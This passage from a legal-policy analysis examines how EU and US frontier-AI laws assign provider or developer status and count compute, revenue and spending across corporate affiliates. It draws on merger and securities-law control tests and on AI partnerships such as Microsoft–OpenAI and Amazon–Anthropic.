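A test based on the market is weak when nobody sells the model, for example if P has A and B train a model that only P's engineers use. The European Commission partly addresses this by treating internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. If P's staff use the model to handle customers' insurance claims, P has probably placed it on the market.

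If P uses the model only to help design its next one, the answer is probably different, because a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble excludes purely internal processes that meet neither condition. The most capable model in a group could then have no provider, at least until the group uses it in a service. California's definition covers this case better, because a company that trains a large enough model itself is a frontier developer whether or not it releases anything.

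EU product law does not clearly settle whether a company places a product on the market by using it internally. The law firm Cooley (2022) found a conflict in the Blue Guide, the EU handbook on product rules to which the AI guidelines refer. The handbook has long excluded goods that a company makes for its own use, but one of its newer examples suggests that a manufacturer places goods on the market when it supplies them to its own employees.

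It is also unclear whether one subsidiary can "supply" a model to another. The Act does not define the word by payment or ownership, and A and B are separate legal persons. If A gives B a finished model for use in B's business, a regulator could argue that A has placed it on the market, even though the same use within a single company would be internal. The argument is weaker if A passes on a half-trained model for more training, because the model is still being developed.

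Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. Yet the Commission expects notification before training ends, and expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from the start of pre-training. One way to reconcile the two is to read these early duties as applying only to a company that intends to place the model on the market. Orrick notes that the Commission had promised to clarify the duties during development, but that the final guidelines contain no significant explanation.

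### Who works on whose behalf

The number of providers depends on whether a company that modifies a model is a contractor or acts independently, but the Act does not define when a company acts on another's behalf. The European Commission leaves this to be judged case by case and says that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. For example, when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the original provider usually keeps the weights and runs the training on its own servers. This suggests that the original provider is making the modification, even if the customer chose the data.

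In the main example, A hands its weights to B, which is some evidence that B acts independently. But the contracts might show that B works for A, if A pays for B's work, approves the training plan and gets the finished weights back. Or P might direct both subsidiaries, in which case both work for P rather than for each other. Common ownership makes these arrangements more likely but does not prove them.

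If B adds less than a third, the group has a reason to call it independent, because neither company is then clearly the provider of the modified version. If B adds more than a third, calling it independent would make both companies providers with systemic-risk duties, so the group may prefer to say that B was working for A. A regulator should therefore give more weight to documents from the time of the training than to the companies' later explanations.

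For Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, the date SpaceX bought Cursor would matter less than it might under a test of common ownership. A regulator would need to know which company released each model in the EU under the Grok name, and whether the other company worked on its behalf. One company can work on another's behalf whether or not they share an owner.

EU legislators have since added wording about corporate groups to another part of the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. The AI Office has this role when the same provider developed both the system and the model, or when the two providers belong to the "same undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies. According to a comparison of the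 negotiating texts on Mondaq, Parliament had wanted "group of undertakings", but the final law uses the Council's narrower phrase.

The new wording determines who supervises a system and does not combine the companies' training compute. It implies that one undertaking can contain several providers, which supports treating A, B and P as separate persons. A company could also argue that the legislature considered corporate groups in 2026 and chose not to mention them in the definition of a provider.

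### What the provider has to know

Under this test, a company can be responsible for training it knows little about. In Variant 2, C carries out the whole run and P releases the result. P must keep technical documentation that, according to the European Commission, covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. C has all of this information, but the definition of a provider does not require C to hand it over, so P has to secure it by contract, preferably before the run starts.

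Medical device regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In Britain, a company that put its name on another firm's device could once hold only a summary of the technical documentation. MHRA (2017), a notice from the medicines and devices regulator, required such companies to hold the full file. It also quoted a requirement that manufacturers control the quality of services and components, however long the chain of subcontractors. For AI models, this approach would prevent P from answering a regulator's questions with C's marketing material.

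Even with full records, P would not have complete control. P can test the finished model for dangerous capabilities, but it cannot undo the theft of weights from C's data centre during training. The provider must protect a systemic-risk model and the model's physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, so P needs rights over C's security during the run.

P's status is less clear if it buys a model that C has already finished and offered to others in the EU. P did not have that model developed in the ordinary sense, and C, as the first supplier, is its provider in the Commission's view. The medical device rule would make P responsible simply for putting its name on the product. The AI Act has an express rule of this kind for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models.

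### The position in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus left the definition of a provider unchanged. In April 2026 the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presented the July 2025 guidelines, and the Commission does not appear to have replaced them since. It has said that it will review them when experience, technology or court rulings make that necessary, and that the one-third rule may change as companies use more compute to modify models.

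Enforcement has begun, however. The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Its power to request information would also let it ask A, B and P for the contracts and training records that show who was working for whom.

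## Thresholds that add up a corporate group's revenue and spending

The state compute tests and the EU market test both start from a model. Another kind of threshold starts from the company and measures its revenue or AI spending together with that of its affiliates. In the running example, such a threshold includes P's $2 billion, although P trained nothing.

### The $500 million test in the states

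The states' $500 million threshold applies to the combined gross revenues of a frontier developer and its affiliates. California counts revenues from the preceding calendar year. A developer above the threshold must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, in addition to the reports that every frontier developer must file.

Suppose A had pre-trained the model with 1.1×10^26 operations, enough to make it a frontier developer on its own. A has no revenue, but P controls it, so P's $2 billion in revenue counts and A is a large frontier developer. This would be true even if P had earned all of that money from supermarkets. If the law ignored affiliates, P could keep any laboratory below the revenue threshold by putting it in a subsidiary with no revenue.

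According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. A laboratory whose parent has $300 million in revenue would have counted as large under the earlier version but doesn't under the enacted one.

The affiliate clause can add to a company's duties only if the company is already a frontier developer. In the main example, where A performs only 9×10^25 operations, neither A nor B is likely to be a frontier developer in California or New York, so the revenue test probably changes nothing there, however much revenue P has. In Illinois, B probably is a frontier developer, so P's revenue would make it a large one.

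Ownership can also change partway through a year. Until SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, Cursor presumably had to count only its own revenue and that of its existing affiliates. Since then SpaceX, which had $18.7 billion in revenue in 2025, has been an affiliate too. California's wording does not settle whether Cursor must count revenue that SpaceX earned before the purchase. The more natural reading is that it must, because the clause covers a developer's affiliates and sets no minimum time for which they must have been affiliates. On the other reading, SpaceX's revenue would not affect Cursor's status until 2027. The question arises only if Cursor is itself a frontier developer.

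### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not yet enacted a frontier AI law, but several bills would create one. Of these, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the most detailed thresholds for corporate groups. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

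The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", using computing power that meets the bill's specifications. Like the similar Illinois wording, this leaves unclear whose compute must pass the threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* omits the computing power condition and describes a frontier developer as an entity that trained, or initiated the training of, such a model. That favours the reading on which B qualifies. However, because the bill does not define "entity", a regulator could not treat A, B and P as a group acting in concert, as one could in New York.

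Under an earlier discussion draft, from June, a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale would have had no duties as a frontier developer, however large its model. The July bill moved the $50 million threshold to a higher tier of developer and added spending to the test.

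| Tier | Group revenue over 36 months | Group spending on AI development over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

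Both conditions must hold for the two upper tiers. The revenue figures look different from the states' partly because they cover three years. The natural reading is that a company adds up its revenue over all 36 months, so $5 billion averages about $1.7 billion a year. If P has had revenue of $2 billion in each of the past three years, its group has $6 billion and meets the revenue condition for the highest tier.

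At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the two training stages together cost $506 million, about half the spending that the middle tier requires. Salaries, data, safety testing and work on other models would also count, and a group that trains a model of this size has probably spent a lot on them. But if P's group is new to AI and this is its first large project, it could be a large developer under the state laws and still be in the lowest tier of the federal bill.

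SpaceX shows how the upper tier might work in practice. Its revenue for 2025 alone is nearly four times the $5 billion threshold, and its AI segment spent $12.7 billion on capital investment that year. But only spending attributable to developing AI counts, and SpaceX rents much of its capacity to Anthropic. To decide whether the group had spent $10 billion on development, a regulator would have to divide the cost of a data centre between training and other uses.

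The bill measures the group on the first day of each month, so an acquisition takes effect quickly. If the bill had been law in August 2026, Cursor would have counted SpaceX's figures from 1 September, provided the affiliate definition covers SpaceX. A developer that becomes large would generally have 90 days to publish its framework.

### Whether payments to contractors count

The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts "amounts paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. The definition does not mention contractors, but nothing in it limits these amounts to work that a company does with its own staff. The money that P pays C to carry out the whole training run in Variant 2 should therefore count as an amount paid for training. A narrower reading would make it easy for a company to stay in a lower tier by outsourcing.

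The definition also applies regardless of how a company accounts for the money. If a developer buys $3 billion of training chips and spreads the cost over five years, its accounts would show $600 million a year, or $1.8 billion over 36 months. Under the bill, it has spent the full $3 billion in the period when it bought the chips.

Payments between affiliates are harder to handle because they can be counted twice. Suppose P pays A and B $506 million for the two training stages, and they pass the whole amount to C for machine time. If a regulator adds up what each company paid, the total is $1.012 billion and the group crosses the $1 billion threshold, although only $506 million left the group. Group accounts normally cancel such internal payments. The bill's word "collectively" suggests the same treatment, but no clause requires it. P could also be tempted to lower the total by having an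 affiliate supply machines or staff below cost.

### Affiliates "through an intermediary"

All of these sums depend on which companies are affiliates. California's definition covers control exercised directly or indirectly, but the July federal text oddly mentions only indirect control. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is controlled by or under common control with the other "through such intermediary".

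Read literally, the definition leaves out even a simple corporate group. P owns A and B directly, not through an intermediary, so its revenue does not count. A regulator might treat P as the intermediary between A and B. That would combine the two subsidiaries' figures but still exclude P's, and since neither subsidiary has any revenue, they would not meet the $50 million revenue condition even if they had spent $10 billion. The definition would work as expected if P put a holding company between itself and the subsidiaries. A group that wanted to avoid the upper tiers would therefore have a reason to remove its holding companies.

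This is very probably a drafting slip. The sponsors' summary describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and mentions no exception for direct subsidiaries. The same text also refers to its numbered definitions by letter, citing paragraph 12 as "subsection (l)". Courts sometimes correct obvious mistakes, but they are reluctant to when they can apply the words as written, and a company facing a yearly audit would have good reason to insist on a literal reading. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would cover direct subsidiaries.

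A defect of this kind would matter more in the July bill than in a state law, because the bill would also override state rules on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. If P's subsidiaries fell into the lowest federal tier by accident, states could not impose the missing requirements on them.

The problem is in the bill as introduced. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte, who is not formally on the new version. On 19 November she released a section-by-section summary of the update, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

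### The other federal proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged in *The strongest AI bills yet* that there were three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The paper compares the bills on licensing, testing and liability but not on how they define a developer or its affiliates, which would determine much of how they apply to a divided training run.

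Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It would require approval before anyone could release an advanced AI model. Such a rule may depend less than a reporting duty does on adding up affiliates' revenue and spending. If the finished model needs approval, P cannot avoid the requirement by choosing which subsidiary releases it. The test for whether a model is advanced enough would still have to count both stages of training, and someone would have to apply for approval with records from both A and B.

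The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use.

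It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues consider this the most important part of the bill. It is also the part that most needs a rule for corporate groups, because a cap without an affiliate clause might not limit anything, whereas a reporting threshold without one lets some companies go unreported. If the government capped compute, an obvious input to limit, and gave every company its own allowance, P could double its total by dividing the work between A and B, and could add a third allowance by founding another subsidiary.

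Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which is not before Congress. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October 2026. Like the July FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would override the state laws without letting the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

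The debate has focused on those points and on the high level of harm a model must threaten before a court could block it, which is the subject of TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Affiliates have had little attention, although a loophole in the definition of a developer might last until Congress acted again, since the state laws would be gone and the department would have no power to adapt the rules. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes a few days after the leak. The company's head of federal affairs said the language on overriding state law was not precise enough.

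### The case for regulating the company

Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the size of the group matters only after someone has trained a large enough model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued for "entity-based" regulation, which would base duties on a company's characteristics, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than on those of any one model.

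One argument for spending thresholds is that a fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. The first model above 10^26 operations was Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A law meant for a handful of systems would then cover a couple of hundred. Spending thresholds also become outdated, but few companies can afford to spend billions of dollars a year on research, and outsiders can often tell which ones they are.

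Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Developers can distil a strong model into one that needs much less compute, and reasoning models use much of their compute after training, when they answer questions. The Center for Data Innovation, however, concludes from these facts that a federal body should define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly, which would keep the model as the starting point.

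Another argument for regulating the organisation is that risks come from how it operates, not only from individual models. Poor security for model weights affects all of a company's models, and employees may use an unreleased system for months before anyone decides whether to sell it. Rules on security, internal use and staff responsibility therefore fit the organisation better than they fit a single training run. A regulator who supervises the organisation also does not have to decide when one model ends and the next begins.

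A threshold based on the whole group's spending is useful for divided training runs because moving work between affiliates does not change the total. The total is the same whether A trains the whole model, B adds a stage or P founds six more subsidiaries, as long as the law counts all of them and excludes their payments to one another. Nobody has to decide whether B inherits A's operations.

### Ball's draft statute

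Ball turned the idea into legislative language in the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would require an AI developer to publish a safety and security framework if it has spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the preceding 36 months, "aggregated with affiliates under common control". The bill has no compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier uses the same figure and period, but applies only to a developer of a frontier model.

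Ball defines a developer as someone who determines the objectives of training or fine-tuning and who "performs or directs" the training, fine-tuning or release. This settles a question that the state laws leave open. If P sets the goals for the model and instructs A and B, P is a developer, whether or not it "initiated" the training. If P only approves budgets, it probably isn't. B is a developer in any case, because the draft treats whoever fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. A is less clearly a developer than under most of the other laws, because if it only carried out P's plan, it performed the training but did not determine the objectives.

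The draft lists "contracted services" as an expenditure, so P's payment to C in Variant 2 counts. In other ways the count is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. An expenditure must be "predominantly" attributable to frontier research and development, so the cost of a data centre used 40% of the time for training and 60% for serving customers might not count at all, whereas the FRONTIER Act would presumably count 40% of it. The draft also relies on standard accounting rules, which usually spread the cost of chips over several years.

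The definition of an affiliate is much fuller than the one in the FRONTIER Act. It covers direct and indirect control, and a company has control if it holds 25% or more of the votes, can appoint a majority of the board, or otherwise exercises a controlling influence. P owns all of A and B, so they are under common control and their spending is added together. P's own spending is less certain to count. Ball probably meant to include the whole group, but "affiliates under common control" might mean only sister companies, and P controls the subsidiaries rather than sharing a controller with them.

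The framework must describe who authorises training runs, how the developer controls risks from its vendors, and the chain of custody for "artifacts", which would include the file of parameter values that A hands to B. It must also name the responsible executive. These details are easy to lose track of when companies share a run. The requirements would not determine whose compute a regulator should count, but the resulting records would show who directed the work.

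Ball's draft gives developers more time than the FRONTIER Act does. A developer that reaches the spending threshold later must publish its framework within 120 days of the date when its audited financial statements first show that it has done so. Audits come after the end of the financial year, so a group whose spending reaches $1 billion in February might not have to publish until well into the following year, when the model could already have been on sale for months.

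### Small companies with rich owners

The most common worry about adding up a group's revenue and spending is that it catches companies that are small in practice. Ball's draft, for example, treats 25% ownership as control. Suppose an investment fund owns 25% of a laboratory that spends $2 billion on frontier research and 25% of a ten-person start-up that fine-tunes open models for dentists. The two companies are then under common control, so their spending is added together. The start-up is a developer and the combined spending exceeds the $1 billion threshold, so it has to publish a safety and security framework even though it may never have had any contact with the laboratory.

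The burden might be modest in practice, because the draft lets a developer exclude models from its framework if it explains why they cannot pose material catastrophic risks. The start-up could perhaps comply in a few pages, but only if the regulator accepts a short document from a company that is legally in the same position as a leading laboratory.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the dental start-up is not a frontier developer if it only adapts models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If it adapts a larger one, even using very little compute, it may be a frontier developer on the wider reading of the developer clause. In that case, if it also belongs to a group with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it falls in the highest tier and must pay a licensed verifier to assess it. An independent start-up doing the same work would owe only the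 basic reports.

There are good reasons to add up the whole group's revenue and spending when a subsidiary is wholly owned, as A and B are. A parent that spends $10 billion on AI can pay for its subsidiary's audit, and exempting small subsidiaries would encourage groups to put their riskiest work in them. The case is much weaker for a company with a 25% shareholder, who may be neither willing to pay for compliance nor able to order it. A minimum contribution would help more than a higher spending threshold. The law could still add up the whole group but exempt any company that had itself used less than, say, 10^24 operations on the model. The minimum would need to be low, and P's subsidiaries would have to count their work together. Otherwise, the group could divide a run into pieces small enough to be exempt.

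### Cheap projects and partners who are not affiliates

The opposite failure, missing a capable model, is potentially more serious. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million chip-hours, which at A's efficiency comes to about 5.3×10^26 operations, more than five times the threshold in the state laws. Staff, data and failed experiments take up much of a real budget, so a developer would reach $1 billion well before it had trained a model that size. Still, the model in the running example cost only $506 million in machine time. If P's group had few other AI expenses, Ball's draft would not require a safety framework for that model, although it could be as capable as one from a group that spends much more.

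Cheaper methods such as distillation widen the gap. The Illinois General Assembly acknowledged in the findings of a House bill on frontier AI that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The aim is to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others. If training became cheaper and dangerous projects cost less than $1 billion, the official could not lower the threshold even after concluding that it was too high.

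The bill's revenue condition creates another gap. A laboratory that raised $12 billion from investors, spent $11 billion of it on research and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, unless an investor with enough revenue controlled it. The state laws have the same weakness, since a frontier developer with no revenue cannot count as large unless its affiliates have enough. Ball's draft avoids this by using a spending test without a revenue condition.

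Adding up affiliates' spending also leaves out partners who are not affiliates. Suppose two unrelated companies each spend $600 million on a model that they train together under a contract. The project costs $1.2 billion, but neither company has spent $1 billion, so both stay below the threshold in Ball's draft and, if they are frontier developers at all, in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. If one then bought the other, the FRONTIER Act would count their spending together from the following month, although the model and the people working on it would be the same.

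## When one company controls another: merger and securities law

Whether two companies are affiliates depends on control, a word that the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois use without defining. The missing definition hardly matters for P, A and B, because a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares controls it under any definition. It is much harder to say whether an investor controls a developer when the investor holds 15% of the shares, supplies most of the computing power and has a contractual right to be consulted. Securities and merger lawyers have long had to classify such relationships. Some of their tests use a fixed percentage, and others require an overall judgment of who has power.

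### The power to direct management and policies

Federal securities law is the most likely source for the missing definition. Rule 405 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), part of the rules on selling shares to the public, defines an affiliate in almost the same words as California's act. The legal reference page *Control Person* reproduces the rule's definition of control, which is the power to direct another person's "management and policies" or to have someone else direct them, whether through voting shares, a contract or anything else. A related SEC rule on bonds, available from FindLaw, is even closer to the act's wording because it uses the phrase "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" in the same order.

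A court would probably adopt this meaning. Judges often assume that a legislature using a technical phrase intends its accepted meaning, and California's own Corporations Code defines control of a corporation in the same terms for most purposes. For a few purposes, though, that code requires more than 50% of the votes, and a company could cite those exceptions to argue for a narrower definition.

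Rule 405 sets no percentage threshold for control. Lawyers look at votes, board seats, executive positions, contracts and family ties, and then judge whether someone could direct the company if they chose to. Directors, senior executives and large shareholders are the people usually considered, and many lawyers start asking questions when someone holds around 10% of the votes. Some older cases used a more practical test of whether the person could get the company to prepare and sign the papers needed to register shares for public sale. The SEC seldom rules on anyone's status in advance, so the company and its lawyers decide, and a court may disagree years later.

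In securities law, the main consequence of being an affiliate is a set of limits on reselling shares, so a cautious lawyer can treat a client as an affiliate in doubtful cases with little loss to the client. Under an AI law, treating an investor as an affiliate in a doubtful case would add the investor's entire revenue to the developer's. A broad reading of "affiliate" that works well for share sales may therefore be a poor precedent for the $500 million threshold.

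Cursor's position in the summer of 2026 shows that control can be open to dispute under the test. Before the purchase closed, SpaceX had an option to buy the company, supplied it with computing power and was training a model with it. A regulator could argue that SpaceX already had the power to direct Cursor by contract. The argument seems weak without evidence that SpaceX could decide what Cursor built, because an option to buy a company does not by itself let the holder run it. Still, ruling the argument out would require reading the contracts.

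### The 50% test in American merger notification

Companies planning a large acquisition in the United States must first notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC. Whether they have to file can depend on the size of the buyer and the target, so the rules have to settle which companies belong together. A company that fails to file on time can face large penalties, which is a good reason for a test that it can apply from its own records. Under section 801.1 of the rules, a person controls an entity if it has any one of these:

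- 50% or more of the voting securities of a corporation
- the contractual power to name 50% or more of a corporation's directors, or of the trustees of certain trusts
- for a partnership, limited liability company (LLC) or other unincorporated entity, a right to 50% or more of the profits, or of the assets if it is dissolved

Lawyers apply the test up the chain of control, one link at a time, until they reach someone whom nobody else controls, the *ultimate parent entity*. *HSR Control Tests/Ultimate Parent Entity*, a practitioners' guide to the rules, explains that the law treats that parent and everything it controls as one "person". In the main example, P controls A and B because it owns all their shares. If P is a listed company and no shareholder has half its votes, P is the ultimate parent, and P, A and B count as one person. An AI law that added up compute this way would attribute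 1.5×10^26 operations to that person, and nobody would need to decide who "initiated" the training.

Control is all or nothing at each link in the ownership chain. If P owned 60% of a holding company that owned 60% of A, P would have an economic interest of only 36% in A, but all of A's figures would count as part of P's group. If P instead had a 49% stake in A and no power over its board, none of them would count. The ultimate parent can be an individual, so two laboratories with the same individual owner belong to the same group even if no company links them. Because the threshold is 50% rather than a majority, an entity can have two parents, as the joint venture in Variant 1 does.

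Oddly, the test for partnerships and LLCs disregards who runs them. An investor with a right to half the profits controls the entity even with no say in management, while a manager with full authority and 1% of the profits does not.

### Decisive influence in the EU

The EU Merger Regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business. It sets no minimum shareholding, and Competition Policy International notes that the influence can come from shares, assets, contracts or a combination of these. The European Commission looks at who can decide a company's budget, business plan and senior appointments. A minority shareholder can have control if the other shares are so widely spread that it regularly wins the vote at shareholders' meetings.

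The Commission uses this open test to decide whether a merger has taken place, and a more mechanical test based on turnover to decide whether the merger is large enough to review. The companies involved must have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU, according to the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*. A lower alternative threshold applies to mergers that affect several member states. Under Article 5(4), a company must include the turnover of any business in which it has more than half the capital, more than half the votes, the power to appoint more than half the board, or the right to manage its affairs. It must also include the turnover of its parents and their other subsidiaries.

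Like Article 5(4), an affiliate clause in an AI law adds up money to compare with a threshold. EU merger law relies mostly on fixed percentages for this task, but the state laws use wording from an open test. They also omit the EU rule that group turnover excludes sales between companies of the same group, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains. A similar exclusion in the FRONTIER Act would prevent a regulator from counting P's $506 million twice.

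Article 5(2) deals with buyers who split a purchase into pieces to keep each one below the thresholds. If the same parties make two or more such deals within two years, the Commission treats them as a single merger on the date of the last deal. It can also treat several steps as one transaction if they depend on each other and the same business ends up in control. Global Legal Post's *European Union* describes contracts that are conditional on one another as the strongest sign of that dependence.

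No current AI law has an equivalent for training runs, but a legislature could easily write one that treats all work by the same companies on the same model within two years as a single run. A's 9×10^25 operations and B's 6×10^25 would then count together whether or not P owned both companies. Developers would rarely gain by waiting out the two years, because the base model would be badly outdated by then. But a developer could avoid the rule by bringing in a new partner for each stage, since the work would then not be by "the same companies".

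### The British ladder

UK law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to influence a company's policy significantly. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British merger regulator, can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control or moves the investor to a higher one.

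The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from de facto control of it. Policy means how the company behaves in its markets, including its strategy and commercial aims. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a CMA decision, says that there is no "bright line" between the two levels and that each covers a range of situations. Votes and board seats are relevant, but so are supply contracts and loans. For AI developers, the CMA also considers whether an agreement to provide computing power makes the developer so dependent on the supplier that the supplier can influence or control its policy.

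### What the regulators decided about AI partnerships

By March 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and OpenAI's non-profit parent ran the company. But Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and until January 2025 it was the only supplier of OpenAI's computing power. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating in December 2023, just after the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

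Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether that influence had become de facto control. Some evidence suggested it had. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, and the CMA found that Microsoft could use its supply of computing power "to exert a high degree of influence". But Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before Altman's dismissal became public, and most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave. OpenAI had meanwhile found new investors, made a deal with Apple and won the right to buy some computing power elsewhere. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not determine it, and that no reviewable merger had taken place.

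This reasoning is useful for the American AI laws because Rule 405's "power to direct" is much closer to de facto control than to material influence. On the facts the CMA found, Microsoft would probably not have been an affiliate of OpenAI under the securities test. The decision is less helpful on timing. The law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* that merger law requires a change in the level of control. An affiliate clause depends only on the current level. An investor may therefore have controlled a company for years even if a regulator finds that no merger took place.

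The American 50% test could have produced a different result. OpenAI was then an LLC, and press reports in 2023 said Microsoft would receive 75% of its profits until it had recovered its investment. If those reports were right, Microsoft might have controlled OpenAI under the profit test without being able to choose any directors. The for-profit business became a corporation in October 2025, after which the test depended on votes rather than profits. Microsoft announced at the time that it held about 27% and had given up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity, while the non-profit kept the power to appoint the board. Microsoft is therefore well short of control under the American test, and probably no closer to de facto control than before.

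Amazon's first investments in Anthropic totalled $4 billion, in notes convertible into non-voting shares. Amazon also became Anthropic's primary cloud provider for certain workloads and gained the right to be consulted on significant business issues. The UK competition regulator, the CMA, said in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that rights of this kind could contribute to material influence, but it did not decide whether they had. It could not review the deal in any case, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies together did not supply 25% of any relevant product or service in the UK.

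Google bought 10% of Anthropic for $300 million in late 2022 and agreed in 2023 to invest up to $2 billion more, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. Google too had non-voting shares, convertible notes, consultation rights and a contract to supply computing power. *The Twelve Days of Platy’mas*, by the law firm Linklaters, reports that this time the CMA did decide the question of influence, finding in November 2024 that the partnership did not give Google's parent, Alphabet, material influence over Anthropic. It adds that the CMA had reached the same result for Microsoft and Mistral AI, where Microsoft's stake was under 1%.

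The FTC studied three of these partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, but did not rule on whether anyone had control. Its staff used the agency's power to demand internal documents, and *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the contract terms. The cloud companies had rights to equity and revenue shares, as well as "consultation, control and exclusivity rights", as quoted by Squire Patton Boggs in *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*. The developers had to spend large sums on their partners' cloud services, and the partners shared key resources and information. Hardly any of these rights would count under the 50% test, but all could be relevant under Rule 405.

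The sums have since grown much larger. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Converting all its notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but a cap that Amazon has chosen not to waive prevents this for now. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon's and Google's shares are all still non-voting, as are the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies alongside the public offering (Anthropic, 2026). Microsoft now has stakes in both OpenAI and one of OpenAI's main rivals.

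Part of the CMA's 2024 reasoning is also out of date. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If 1% of that came from British customers, a single quarter would exceed the UK turnover threshold, which Parliament has since raised to £100 million. The CMA could no longer avoid the question of Amazon's influence on the ground that Anthropic was too small, although it could still review the relationship only if Amazon's control had recently increased.

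### Who controls Anthropic

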